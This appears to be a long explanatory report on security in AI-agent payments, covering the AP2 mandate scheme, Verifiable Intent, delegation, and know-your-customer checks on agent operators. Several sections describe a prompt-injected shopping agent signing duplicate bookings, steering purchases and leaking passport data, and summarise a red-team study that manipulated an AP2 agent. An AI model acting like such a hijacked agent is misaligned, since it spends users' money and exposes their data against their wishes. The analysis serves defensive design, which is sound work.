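The designers expect a language model to run the shopping agent, and they treat that agent as a potential attacker. They forbid using a language model for the trusted surface. In every role, all checking must happen in deterministic code, meaning ordinary software that gives the same answer every time and that nobody can persuade to change it.

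One company may fill several or all of these roles. The confirmation screen can be part of the same app as the shopping agent, as long as ordinary code runs it. This makes AP2 easier to adopt, but a hotel should not assume that a different, independent party fills each of the five roles.

### Open and closed mandates

AP2 splits the traveller's permission into two mandates. The *checkout mandate* covers what the agent may buy and goes to the hotel. The *payment mandate* covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and with which card, and goes to the wallet, the card network and the payment processor. The wallet therefore doesn't need to receive the traveller's choice of room.

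Each mandate can be closed or open. A *closed* mandate authorizes one exact purchase. If the traveller is looking at the screen when the hotel quotes its final price, the traveller approves closed mandates directly. An *open* mandate sets limits before anyone knows what the purchase will be. The traveller needs one to tell the agent to book as soon as a room falls below 400 dollars and then go to bed. In simplified form, the open payment mandate might contain this:

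```
maximum:    400 USD
payees:     Hotel A, Hotel B
card:       ending 4242
agent key:  (the agent's public key)
expires:    Friday 18:00
```

The booking then proceeds as follows.

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate and puts its own public key in both.
2. The trusted surface shows the terms to the traveller, who approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint. The surface creates the signed mandates and passes them to the agent.
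3. During the night the agent finds a room at Hotel A for 390 dollars. The hotel sends it a *checkout*, a description of the order and price under the hotel's own signature.
4. The agent writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for this order and signs both with its private key.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the wallet, which checks them and releases a payment token for this order.
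6. The agent sends the token to the hotel along with the open and closed checkout mandates. The hotel checks the mandates and starts the payment.
7. The processor confirms that the token belongs to this order. The hotel and the processor then return signed receipts.

The closed payment mandate contains a digest of the checkout that the hotel signed, so a thief who steals the mandate cannot attach it to a different order. Each closed mandate also contains a digest of the open mandate it is based on, so nobody can pair it with a more permissive one.

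The agent's key in the open mandate protects against misuse of copies. Someone who finds the traveller's open mandate in a log file can read it, but can't use it to make a booking without the agent's private key. This makes it safer than a bearer token, which anyone who holds it can use.

The hotel and the wallet must both check every limit they receive and treat any limit they don't recognise as failed. AP2 lets anyone define new types of limit, so the traveller's mandate might include one for "refundable until noon". A hotel whose software doesn't recognise it must refuse, and can return an error that sends the agent back to the traveller for direct approval. This rule is cautious, but the traveller may lose the room if they are asleep when the agent asks. Agents that book travel will probably face such refusals often until hotels agree on a common set of limits for dates, refunds and room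 types.

The draft also has inconsistencies that could affect payments. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but its example of that limit is 100.50. Another example on the same page uses 20000 to mean 200 dollars. A wallet built from the wrong example could read a 400-dollar limit as 40,000 dollars. UCP, a shopping protocol that can carry AP2 mandates, documents another inconsistency. One part of version 0.2 requires a particular class of signature algorithm for the hotel's checkout, while another accepts any algorithm if the signed data contains enough randomness. Two companies could each follow the text and still reject each other's signatures.

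### Whose signature stands for the traveller's consent

A mandate is only as good as the process that produced it, and AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows two arrangements.

In the *user credential* arrangement, an issuer that the hotel trusts, such as a bank, gives the traveller a digital credential. The trusted surface signs the mandate with it, and the issuer vouches that the surface signs only after the traveller agrees. One credential works with many agents, so the hotel doesn't need to know each operator.

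In the *trusted agent provider* arrangement, the operator shows the traveller a confirmation screen and then signs the mandate with its own key. The operator has to keep that key out of the agent's reach so that a hijacked agent cannot sign its own mandate. A dishonest operator could still sign one without the traveller's agreement, because nothing in the mandate comes from the traveller. The hotel therefore relies on the operator's claim that its customer agreed, much as it does with Visa's approved agents. The arrangement is simpler to set up, and it may be good enough for a large operator with a reputation to lose. A mandate from an unknown start-up records the claim but gives the hotel little evidence that it is true.

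Even when the signature is genuine, the traveller may not have noticed what the terms allow. The agent drafts the terms, so an agent that has already read a malicious page might propose a limit of 4,000 dollars or add the attacker's flat to the list of payees. AP2's defence is the confirmation screen, which works if the traveller reads it. NIST's warning about people who click "allow" without reading applies here too.

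### What Verifiable Intent adds

Mastercard published *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, a companion scheme developed with Google, on 5 March 2026. The version 0.1 draft arranges the evidence in layers, and each layer names the key that must sign the next.

| Layer | Who signs | What it contains | Typical lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The credential provider | The traveller's email address, the last digits of the card and the public key of the traveller's device | About a year |
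| 2 | The traveller's device | The limits and the agent's public key, or the final purchase if the traveller is present | 24 hours to 30 days, or about 15 minutes if the traveller is present |
| 3 | The agent | The final purchase, in one part for the card network and one for the merchant | About 5 minutes |

The third layer exists only when the agent acts alone. Its two parts share a reference, so the network and the hotel can confirm that they are looking at the same order.

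Verifiable Intent lets a card issuer or network check the chain itself instead of asking the operator for its logs. It overlaps with AP2 more than Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, suggests when he describes AP2 as the way participants define and communicate consent and Verifiable Intent as the way they prove it to others. AP2's mandates are already signed evidence, and the two schemes use the same credential format. Verifiable Intent mainly settles choices that AP2 leaves open. The traveller's device signs the limits with a key that the credential provider has tied to the card, so an operator can't produce the traveller's consent with its own key. Verifiable Intent also suggests specific lifetimes, while AP2 recommends only the shortest that will let the agent finish the task.

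Thirty days is a long time for a payment permission to stay valid when the designers treat the software holding it as a potential attacker. That period may suit an agent that watches prices for a month, but a mandate for a booking that must be made by Friday should expire on Friday.

Verifiable Intent also states which limits software can enforce when the agent buys: amounts, payees and merchants. Product names, brands, colours and sizes serve only as background information. If a traveller asked for a quiet room and the agent booked one above a nightclub, the words "quiet room" may help in a dispute, but they would not have stopped the payment. The specification leaves dispute handling to others.

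In Mastercard's launch statement, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026) said the company would build the scheme into its Agent Pay service in the following months. He also suggested that merchants could use the record to decide whether to ask the customer to confirm again before an agent completes a purchase. The hotel could then let a 150-dollar booking through but ask the traveller about a 390-dollar one.

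### Standards still under construction

Google and Mastercard have handed their schemes to the FIDO Alliance, which announced its work on agents on 28 April 2026. Two groups share the work, and the announcement describes only one as newly formed.

The new Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group deals with how people can delegate actions to agents without giving them passwords, and how to distinguish a user's actions from an agent's. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chaired it at launch. The Payments Technical Working Group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is writing specifications for purchases by agents, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. According to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, the group will evaluate and further develop both contributions, so the final specifications may differ from either.

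In September 2026 Shikiar still described the main pieces as work ahead: a phishing-resistant way for users to authorize agents, a way for merchants and banks to verify that authorization, and auditable limits that users can revoke. Anyone building on AP2 today is building on a draft. But the membership is encouraging because it includes both Mastercard and Visa, which compete, and a hotel would much rather support one format for mandates than two.

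The card system also has to carry details of what a consumer authorized an agent to do. Merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange these details, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), a news report of 2 October. So the bank that issued the traveller's card may see a 390-dollar hotel charge but not the 400-dollar limit. EMVCo, the technical body that manages chip card specifications, has asked for comments on a draft framework for agent payments.

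### Two bookings of 390 dollars

Suppose the traveller has signed the open mandate above, which allows one room at Hotel A or Hotel B for at most 400 dollars. Overnight, the agent reads a web page with planted instructions and falls under an attacker's control. It requests a 390-dollar checkout from each hotel, then signs a separate closed payment mandate for each under the same open mandate.

The wallet checks the mandate for Hotel A. The agent's signature is valid, the hotel is on the list, the card is the right one, the mandate has not expired, and the price of 390 dollars is under the 400-dollar limit, so the wallet releases a token. The mandate for Hotel B then passes for the same reasons. Each hotel sees an order for one room that matches the checkout it signed. The traveller pays 780 dollars for two rooms, even though each check was done correctly.

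The amount limit causes the trouble. In AP2 an *amount range* applies to each payment separately:

payment ≤ 400

390 ≤ 400, and again 390 ≤ 400

A *budget* takes earlier payments into account:

earlier payments + this payment ≤ 400

0 + 390 = 390 passes, but 390 + 390 = 780 fails

AP2 also defines a budget, and whoever evaluates it must keep a running total. But under the specification, budgets are meant for mandates that the agent may use repeatedly, such as a monthly grocery order. A one-off booking would normally carry only an amount range, so its limits wouldn't require the wallet to keep any record.

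For one-off purchases, AP2 requires the shopping agent not to present an open mandate again unless it has received a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assigns this duty to the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent, which would be the language model, the part that a prompt injection takes over. This may be a slip for "deterministic", since the same passage requires the agent's software to protect the receipts from interference by the model. The wallet, the network and the processor "MAY" reject overlapping mandates, but are not required to.

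| Duty under AP2 v0.2 | Who has it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Put the agent's public key in an open mandate | Whoever creates the mandate | Compulsory |
| Choose the shortest workable expiry | Whoever creates the mandate | Recommended |
| Test the purchase against every limit received | Hotel, wallet and, where involved, the network | Compulsory |
| Check that the payment token belongs to this order | Payment processor | Compulsory |
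| Avoid using an open mandate twice | Shopping agent | Compulsory |
| Refuse a second use of an open mandate | Wallet, network or processor | Optional |
| Give the user a way to manage active mandates | Shopping agent | Recommended |
| Deal only with trusted agents | Hotel or trusted surface | Optional |

The table sets strict requirements for what each party can see directly and looser ones for what has happened elsewhere. The only mandatory rule against double use applies to the party that the designers themselves treat as an attacker.

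Operators can add a safeguard within AP2's existing text. Its *Implementation Considerations* suggests having ordinary code control access to the agent's private key and inspect each closed mandate before signing it. If the language model then requests a second signature, the code withholds it because it has already signed a mandate for 390 dollars and received no rejection. This protects the traveller if someone hijacks an honest operator's agent, but a dishonest operator can change the code. Neither hotel can tell whether the code exists.

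The wallet is a better place for the check, because both payment requests pass through it. A wallet could refuse any second use of a one-off mandate. The trusted surface could also require a budget of 400 dollars and a repeat limit of one, so that the wallet would have to keep count. This works only if one system counts all the payments. If the mandate allows two cards from two different wallets, each wallet receives one request for 390 dollars and approves it. The mandate should therefore name a single card, or the network should count the payments.

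Each of the two closed mandates contains a digest of the same open mandate, so anyone who compares them afterward can prove that the agent used the open mandate twice. AP2 doesn't define how the parties would retrieve the closed mandates or who would bear the loss.

### Keeping count of a shared budget

*Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, an IETF Internet-Draft from September 2026, addresses the problem that a signed token alone cannot enforce a budget shared among several servers. The draft combines a signed permission with a stored record of what the agent has used, and it reserves money before the agent acts. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, so its publication does not mean that the IETF has endorsed the idea.

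| Event | Reserved or spent | Still available |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller signs the permission | 0 | 400 |
| The agent asks to pay Hotel A 390 dollars | 390 | 10 |
| The agent asks to pay Hotel B 390 dollars | Refused, still 390 | 10 |
| The connection to Hotel A fails before it answers | Still 390 | 10 |

The check and the reservation have to happen in one step. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests could both get through, as in Blackburn and colleagues' example of company payments.

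In the last row, Hotel A may or may not have taken the money before the connection failed. The draft counts a payment as spent if it may have had an effect in the outside world. This prevents the traveller from losing more than 400 dollars, but if Hotel A never made the booking, the agent can't try Hotel B until somebody finds out what happened. That could be very annoying for a traveller at an airport at midnight, but it seems the right rule for payments.

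Keeping count has other drawbacks. A central record must be available whenever an agent wants to buy, and whoever keeps it learns where the traveller spends money. Card networks already run such systems, which is a reason to expect that they will do the counting for consumer purchases. No card network handles permissions to file tax forms or cancel subscriptions, so the service itself would have to record each use.

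### Passing the permission to another agent

The traveller's agent may hand the hotel booking to a specialist agent, which may ask a third to handle payment. AP2 describes such delegation as possible in principle but leaves it out of version 0.2.

OAuth's token exchange can record a chain of actors in a token, where the current actor's entry can contain the previous actor's, and so on. Under RFC 8693, however, a service must base its access decision only on the current actor and the token's main fields, and treat the earlier actors as informational. The hotel can see that three agents were involved in the booking, but the list does not prove what the first allowed the second to do.

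Capability tokens take a different approach. A capability token is a signed permission that its holder can pass on with extra restrictions, but never with fewer. Each new link contains the next holder's public key and the signature of the previous holder:

1. The traveller signs "one hotel booking, at most 400 dollars" for agent A.
2. Agent A adds "Lisbon only, at most 300 dollars" and signs it over to agent B.
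3. Agent B adds "Hotel A only" and signs it over to agent C.

Agent C presents the whole chain to the hotel. The hotel checks every signature and accepts only what every link permits:

allowed = link 1 ∩ link 2 ∩ link 3

In this example, the combined limits allow one booking at Hotel A in Lisbon for at most 300 dollars. If agent B had written "at most 5,000 dollars" in its link, the limit would still be 300 dollars because the first two links still apply, and removing them would break the signatures. The hotel can also trace the permission back to the traveller without having dealt with agents A or B before, if it has a reason to trust the traveller's key.

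Shrinking each permission does not limit the total, though. Agent A, which holds a 400-dollar permission, can sign a 300-dollar permission over to agent B and another to agent D. Each is narrower than the original and both chains are valid, but together they allow 600 dollars, which repeats the double booking one level further down.

In the bounded-capability draft, delegation transfers authority instead of copying it. When agent A gives 300 dollars of authority to agent B, A keeps only 100. It can give agent D at most that remainder:

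A's remainder + B's share + D's share ≤ 400

The signed chain lets a stranger such as the hotel verify that each step was narrower than the last. The hotel cannot tell from the signatures whether all the branches together stay within the original amount, because a chain shows only its own links and not the other permissions that agent A may have handed out. Somebody therefore has to keep a running total across the branches. A permission that can safely be used more than once, such as reading a price list, needs only the chain.

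A signed chain can't show whether agent B was following its own instructions or an attacker's when it signed. More agents read more web pages and messages, which gives an attacker more openings. A short chain whose links each grant limited permissions is safer than a long one, even if both are equally well signed.

### Prompt injection inside a valid mandate

Prompt injection works because an agent may not clearly separate its own trusted instructions from untrusted outside data, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. AP2's designers assume that nobody can currently prevent it, so they aim to limit the damage. They claim that checking the mandate's limits ensures that the worst financial and logical effects are "strictly bounded".

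That aim is right, but the claim is too strong for version 0.2 as written. If nobody has to count the purchases, the limit applies to each purchase and not to the mandate as a whole, so an attacker who controls the agent could sign five bookings as easily as two. With a counter, the financial claim holds, and the traveller can lose at most 400 dollars.

*Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a red-team study from January, tested how a payment agent behaves under such attacks. The researchers built a working shopping agent on AP2 and tried to manipulate it with text they planted or entered directly. They changed which products the agent recommended and got it to reveal sensitive user data. They did not need to break any cryptography because the attacks targeted the language model, which infers what the user wants from product descriptions and the conversation.

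The study covered only one prototype, and a commercial agent may have filters and separations that a research build lacks. It also came out before version 0.2, so it did not test the current open and closed mandates. It shows that these failures can happen in an AP2 agent, but not how often they would happen in a deployed one. Still, neither result depends on anything that version 0.2 fixed. A better mandate does not stop a product description from influencing which permitted product the agent chooses, and it does not control what the agent tells others.

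For the traveller's booking, the possible harms sort out roughly like this.

| What the hijacked agent does | Does the mandate stop it? |
|---|---|
| Books a 900-dollar suite | Yes |
| Pays a hotel that is not on the list | Yes, if the mandate has a list |
| Books the worse of two permitted hotels | No |
| Books a poor room at 390 dollars when a good one costs 250 | No |
| Books at both hotels | Only if somebody counts |
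| Sends the traveller's passport details to an attacker | No |
| Proposes an overly generous mandate | Only if the traveller reads the screen |

A careful attacker who hijacks an agent to make money will read the mandate, find the most profitable purchase it allows and buy exactly that. Loosemore (2026) remarks in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, that a well-behaved agent will stay within its permission and a hijacked one won't, but the claim about hijacked agents assumes a careless attacker.

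A hijacked agent can misuse whatever freedom of choice the traveller gave it. A mandate for "any hotel in Lisbon under 400 dollars" lets the attacker choose any hotel in the city within that limit. Naming one hotel, room type and pair of dates leaves the attacker almost no choice, but the traveller has then done most of the agent's work. A reasonable middle course is a mandate with a short list of hotels and a cap close to the expected price. If rooms usually cost 250 dollars, a limit of 280 removes most of what an attacker could gain from overcharging.

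Payment limits don't stop an agent from leaking sensitive data such as a passport number. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* proposes sending such data directly from the user to the service, so that the agent never holds it and cannot leak it. In prompt injection tests, a version of A2A with this and the paper's other changes leaked substantially less sensitive data, with little added delay. The hotel could adopt the same idea today by sending the traveller a link to enter passport details after the agent has made the booking.

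## Checking who stands behind an operator

Suppose the hotel accepts a signed booking from booker.example and later finds that the guest used a stolen card. The hotel wants its money back, but all it knows about the operator is a web address and a public key, which anybody can get. To recover the money, it needs a *legal person*, a human or organisation that can own property, sign contracts and be sued.

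### Tying a key to a company

Suppose the operator calls itself Booker Travel Ltd. An issuer that wants to vouch for it has four things to do:

1. Confirm that the company exists, by looking up its number, name and address in the official register.
2. Confirm that the applicant may act for the company, by checking the applicant's identity and finding that person among the directors, or by asking a director.
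3. Confirm that the applicant controls the key, by sending a random number and getting it back signed with booker.example's private key.
4. Sign a credential that contains the company's name and number, the public key and an expiry date.

An issuer in a hurry is most likely to neglect checking whether the applicant has the right to act for the company. Company registers are largely public, so a swindler can copy a real travel firm's registration number and address and submit them with their own key. If the issuer checks only the register and the key, it will tie the swindler's key to the real firm's name, and the hotel will have no way to detect the fraud.

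Even a careful issuer may name a company that isn't worth suing. A *shell company* has a legal identity but no real business. Findley, Nielson and Sharman write in *Global Shell Games* (2012) that customers can set one up online within days or even hours, for between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. Most shell companies are lawful, and some serve as holding companies. But if one with no assets owes the hotel money, the hotel can recover something only by finding the people who control it.

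### The steps of a KYC check

Banks have dealt with this problem for decades under know-your-customer (KYC) rules. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, expects banks to take roughly these steps.

| Step | What a bank does with Booker Travel Ltd | How a fraudster may get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Asks for the company's name, number, address and directors | Lies |
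| Verification | Compares the answers with registers, passports and other independent evidence | Steals or forges documents |
| Beneficial ownership | Traces the shares to the humans who finally own or control the company | Puts another person's name on the shares |
| Risk rating | Decides how closely to look, given the country, the trade and the people | Picks a dull trade in a safe country |
| Monitoring | Compares the payments with the business the company described | Behaves well for months, then moves a lot of money quickly |
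| Reliance | Accepts a check that another regulated firm has already made | Finds the laxest firm whose checks the bank accepts |

The *beneficial owner* is the human who finally controls a company, however many other companies stand in between. Suppose Anna owns 60% of a holding company, and the holding company owns 50% of Booker Travel. A common method multiplies the shares:

0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30

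Many rules set the threshold for beneficial ownership at 25%, so Anna's 30% stake makes her a beneficial owner of Booker Travel. If she spreads her stake over several relatives, each may hold less than 25%. The rules therefore also require identifying anyone who controls the company by other means, such as the power to appoint its directors.

Issuing a credential differs from a bank's KYC check mainly in what happens afterwards. The bank sees the company's payments every day and can freeze the account. A credential issuer may see the applicant only once, and hotels then rely on its signature for a year without ever reporting back. Under FATF's rules, a bank that relies on another firm's KYC check remains responsible if the check was bad. A hotel also bears the loss from a bad check, but it usually has no agreement with the issuer and no right to see the documents behind the check.

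### Asking for an untraceable company

Findley and colleagues tested whether firms that set up companies for customers follow the KYC rule. These firms file the paperwork and pay the government fee, and if they don't record who really owns the company, usually nobody does.

The team found 3,773 such firms by searching the web and wrote to them as 21 invented consultants. Each consultant wanted a company in order to limit liability, pay less tax and keep business confidential. In all but one version of the email, the consultant also asked which identity documents the firm required. The researchers sent 7,466 emails to firms in 182 countries and assigned the versions at random, so they could attribute differences in the average response to the wording. They solicited offers but never bought a company.

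A reply met the standard for proper identification if the firm asked for a notarised or certified copy of a government photo ID. Of the replies, 48% fell short of this standard, including the 22% that asked for no documents. One American firm wrote that it needed only a name for the new company.

The table gives the results for the main versions in the international sample, as shares of all emails sent.

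| Version of the email | No documents | Weaker ID | Certified ID | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo: customer from a rich, low-risk country | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Mentions the FATF rule | 9.0% | 16.4% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 48.6% |
| Mentions the rule and penalties | 7.6% | 19.3% | 15.9% | 7.6% | 49.6% |
| Offers extra money for confidentiality | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |
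| Corruption risk: government procurement in a high-corruption country | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Terrorist-financing risk: works in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |

The apparently corrupt customer could get a company without showing documents about as easily as the harmless one, and firms asked the corrupt customer for certified ID less often. The supposed terrorist financier had more trouble, but 23 of 425 emails still brought an offer that required no documents. Telling firms about the rule made no clear difference. In a separate sample of American firms, however, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, cut offers that required no documents from 11.1% to 7.6%. Perhaps firms worry more about a nearby authority that can punish them than about a distant standard-setter.

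The evidence on bribery is weaker than Findley and colleagues suggest when they conclude that a significant proportion of firms "can be bribed". Offering extra money reduced requests for certified ID from 18.9% to 14.2%, but firms' offers to proceed without any documents also fell, though not by a statistically significant amount.

Firms in tax havens followed the rule much more often than firms in rich countries. On average, a customer had to approach about 25 firms in tax havens to get one offer without documents, but only about 8 in developed countries. Good Authority's *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* describes a journalist who set up companies in Belize and Delaware in 2012. Only the Belize firm asked for identification. A hotel that trusts an operator with an American company over one with a Cayman Islands company may be choosing the one whose owner is less likely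 to have been identified.

Some firms might have stayed silent to turn away customers who seemed suspicious. To test this, the researchers asked the firms that had never replied a harmless question, whether they were still in business. More than 90% ignored that too, so suspicion probably explains little of the silence.

The emails date from 2010 and 2011, but firms' checks don't seem to have improved much since. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the emails with a second round from 2020 and 2021. Offers without documents rose from 8.7% to 10% of approaches, and requests for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds used different lists of firms, so the small rise may not reflect a real change.

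Banks did little better at telling risky customers from safe ones. For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) formed real shell companies with different risk profiles and asked banks around the world for accounts. The banks barely distinguished between high-risk and low-risk companies, and the amount of money on offer made little difference either. The researchers think habit may explain this better than greed, with staff following a routine whoever the customer is.

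### How many issuers an applicant has to try

A fraudster who gets refused can simply try somebody else. If a share q of issuers asks for nothing, and an applicant tries n of them at random, the chance of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

The study gives two values for q. Of the firms that replied, 22% asked for no documents, so q = 0.22 if each reply counts as a try. Of all approaches, including unanswered ones, 8.7% led to an offer that required no documents, so q = 0.087 if each email counts as a try. The last column shows a much stricter industry, in which only one issuer in a hundred asks for no documents.

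| Tries (n) | q = 0.22, counting replies | q = 0.087, counting emails | q = 0.01, hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 9% | 1% |
| 5 | 71% | 37% | 5% |
| 10 | 92% | 60% | 10% |
| 20 | 99% | 84% | 18% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 99% | 39% |

An applicant who sends 33 emails has a 95% chance of success at the lower of the study's two rates. A person can send that many in an afternoon, and a script can do it in a few seconds. Even in the stricter industry, an applicant who tries fifty issuers has about a 40% chance of success.

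The hotel can use the same formula to decide how many issuers to accept. If 22% of issuers ask for nothing, and the hotel accepts credentials from five issuers without checking their practices, there is a 71% chance that at least one of the five asks for nothing. A fraudster needs only one such issuer, so the quality of the worst issuer matters more than the average.

These percentages are a rough guide, because firms that sell companies differ from firms that issue credentials to operators. The formula also assumes that attempts are random and independent. Fraudsters who swap tips can go straight to a lax issuer and succeed on the first attempt. But issuers could tell one another about refused applicants, which would make each further attempt harder.

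### Penalties and ownership registers

Regulators punish banks for bad KYC, sometimes heavily. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiracy to commit money laundering and other charges, and agreed to pay about $3 billion. According to the Justice Department, from 2018 to 2024 the bank did not automatically monitor 92% of its transactions by volume, worth about $18 trillion. One laundering network moved about $123 million through accounts for at least five shell companies, even though the same people signed for several of them.

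The bank had names on file for those accounts, but its monitoring failed, and a one-off credential includes no monitoring. The case also shows how slowly penalties arrive. Payments went unmonitored for six years, which would be a long wait for a hotel that is owed money for last weekend.

A public register of beneficial owners could make this easier by letting the issuer look up Booker Travel and find Anna, but the United States has mostly abandoned its move towards one. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States and kept the duty only for foreign companies that register to do business there. A Delaware shell company therefore doesn't have to report its owner, though banks still have duties to ask about the owners of companies that open accounts.

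The European Union kept its registers but narrowed access to them after its Court of Justice ruled in November 2022 that opening them to the general public violated privacy rights. EU laws adopted in 2024 give access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists and, in some circumstances, businesses about to deal with a company. Member states had until July 2026 to put those rules into national law. A common rulebook, which sets the ownership threshold at 25% or more, is due to apply from July 2027. An issuer could perhaps use these registers when it vets an operator, but a hotel can't file a request for every booking.

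A register also helps only if somebody checks the entries. Findley, Gullo and colleagues found that the British register listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", because owners had to declare who they were but didn't have to prove it. Britain began requiring identity checks for directors and owners in November 2025, and the EU's 2024 laws also require registers to verify what companies submit.

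### Phone companies that grade their own customers

American phone companies already run a system in which the firm closest to a customer vouches for that customer to others. Robocallers often *spoof* their number, making a false one appear on the recipient's screen. Under the STIR/SHAKEN standards, the phone company where a call starts signs the caller's number and adds a grade. The company that delivers the call checks the signature and can use the grade in deciding whether to block the call or label it as spam.

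| Grade | What the phone company claims |
|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number |
| B | It knows the customer but has not verified the right to the number |
| C | It cannot make either claim, for instance because the call came from abroad |

A phone company gives a call a B when it knows who the customer is, and an A when it also knows that the customer may use the number. The two grades correspond to different questions about an agent. A swindler calling from their own number can properly receive an A, so neither grade shows that a call is honest.

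In the best-known failure, in 2024, Lingo Telecom gave A grades to 3,978 robocalls that carried a faked recording of President Biden's voice and a spoofed number. Lingo had accepted its customer's own assurance that it had the right to use the number, according to *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator. DLA Piper's *FCC seeks more prescriptive KYC obligations for originating providers* (2026) reports that a settlement required Lingo to identify and verify its customers in more detail.

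Lingo's case was not rare. The American Bankers Association analysed 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, shops and healthcare providers, and found that more than half carried an A or a B. The A grades must be wrong, since the callers had no right to the numbers. Some of the B grades may be accurate, because a B doesn't cover the caller's right to use the number. The FCC also cites data from Transaction Network Services, which sells call analysis. In the first half of 2025, certain large carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while smaller carriers gave one to 57%.

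More recent figures suggest that the grades are still somewhat informative. In TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), robocalls made up 1.6% of calls graded A, 3.8% of those graded B and 7.8% of those graded C. TransNexus sells robocall prevention and measures only calls that reach its customers.

A receiving company that simply trusted every A would still let through a lot of robocalls, because A is by far the most common grade. Out of 1,000 calls that arrived in August, about 338 carried an A, 57 a B and 80 a C. Multiplying by the rates above gives

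338 × 0.016 ≈ 5 robocalls with an A

57 × 0.038 ≈ 2 with a B

80 × 0.078 ≈ 6 with a C

Roughly two in five of the graded robocalls had the best grade, an A. The ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A to 71% of all the calls they signed. A phone company that profits from robocalls has an incentive to grade them generously, and it can sign those grades with a genuine key.

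Some wrong grades arise more innocently. A wholesale phone company may sell to a reseller, which sells to another reseller, which sells to the caller. The wholesaler knows its own customer but not the caller. Agents will probably create the same gap. If Booker Travel runs its agent on a large AI company's platform and the platform signs the requests, the hotel learns only that the requests come from a customer of the platform. It can't tell whether the platform asked who that customer was.

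### Tighter rules for the graders

The FCC responded in April and May 2026 with proposals that mostly spell out what phone companies must do before they vouch for anyone. The existing rule requires companies to take "affirmative, effective measures" to know their customers but leaves the details to them. Under the May proposals, a company could give an A or a B only after meeting specific know-your-customer requirements. To give an A, it would also need to have assigned the customer's number itself or hold a certificate from the company that did.

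The FCC also wants each phone company to vet any other phone company whose traffic it accepts. It would collect:

- the legal name, with supporting records, and any other names used in the past three years
- a real business address, which could not be a post-office box or a virtual office
- the names of everyone who owns 10% or more
- copies of government ID for owners and managers
- any criminal or regulatory investigations of the company or its leaders in the past five years
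- whether another phone company has refused or ended service

The last item partly addresses shopping among issuers. It will catch careless applicants, but a fraudster can get away with lying about past refusals unless phone companies also share records of them.

The FCC justifies stricter checks on phone companies than on callers on the grounds that there are far fewer companies. The United States has about 471 million phone connections, but only 10,872 companies are in the database that phone companies must join before others may accept their calls. The argument applies fairly well to agents, because checking operators is much less work than checking every user. It no longer holds if millions of people run their own agents at home, since each of them is then an operator.

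Removing a bad phone company is slow. The FCC warned Belthrough about suspected illegal traffic in September 2025 but did not order its removal until March 2026, according to TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026). The industry body that controls who may sign calls told FCC staff that it has never permanently revoked a company's permission on its own initiative, except over unpaid fees or missing revenue data needed to calculate them. The FCC went further on 19 November 2026, when it voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to American phone numbers (Phillips, *Fed up with robocalls?*, 2026).

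STIR/SHAKEN's signatures work as designed, but for years nobody specified exactly what a phone company must know before it signs a call with an A grade. Anyone who builds a grading system for agents could learn from this that the grades need outside checks from the start.

### "Know your agent" services and the vLEI

Several companies now offer "know your agent" checks, modeled on know-your-customer (KYC) checks, but the label has no fixed meaning. One service may look up the operator in a company register, another may attach a verified human to each agent, and a third may record what the user permitted. *Who verifies the verifier?* (Singal, 2026) describes Indicio's plan to use digital credentials to give agents both identities and delegated authority. These are separate claims, so a hotel should find out which of them the seller checked before accepting a "verified agent" label.

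The verifiable Legal Entity Identifier, or vLEI, has a more definite meaning. It builds on the LEI, a 20-character code that identifies a company or other organisation in a global database. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a non-profit body, oversees both. An LEI record contains the organisation's official name, address and registration number, and often its parent companies. Anybody can look up and copy an LEI, so the code alone proves nothing about who is using it. The vLEI adds signatures, in a chain:

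1. GLEIF approves an issuer, which it calls a Qualified vLEI Issuer, and signs a credential for it.
2. The issuer checks that Booker Travel has a valid LEI and that the people applying may represent it. It then signs a credential for the company's key.
3. People at the company receive credentials for their roles, such as finance director. The issuer signs some of these, and the company can sign others itself.

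The hotel's software can follow the signatures back to GLEIF and check immediately whether anyone has revoked a credential along the way. GLEIF's November 2025 slides, *Expanding vLEI Ecosystem*, call the vLEI the only digital tool that can verify the connection among organisations, persons and roles. GLEIF is promoting its own product, but verifying that connection is useful because it directly addresses the problem of a swindler copying a real firm's registration number.

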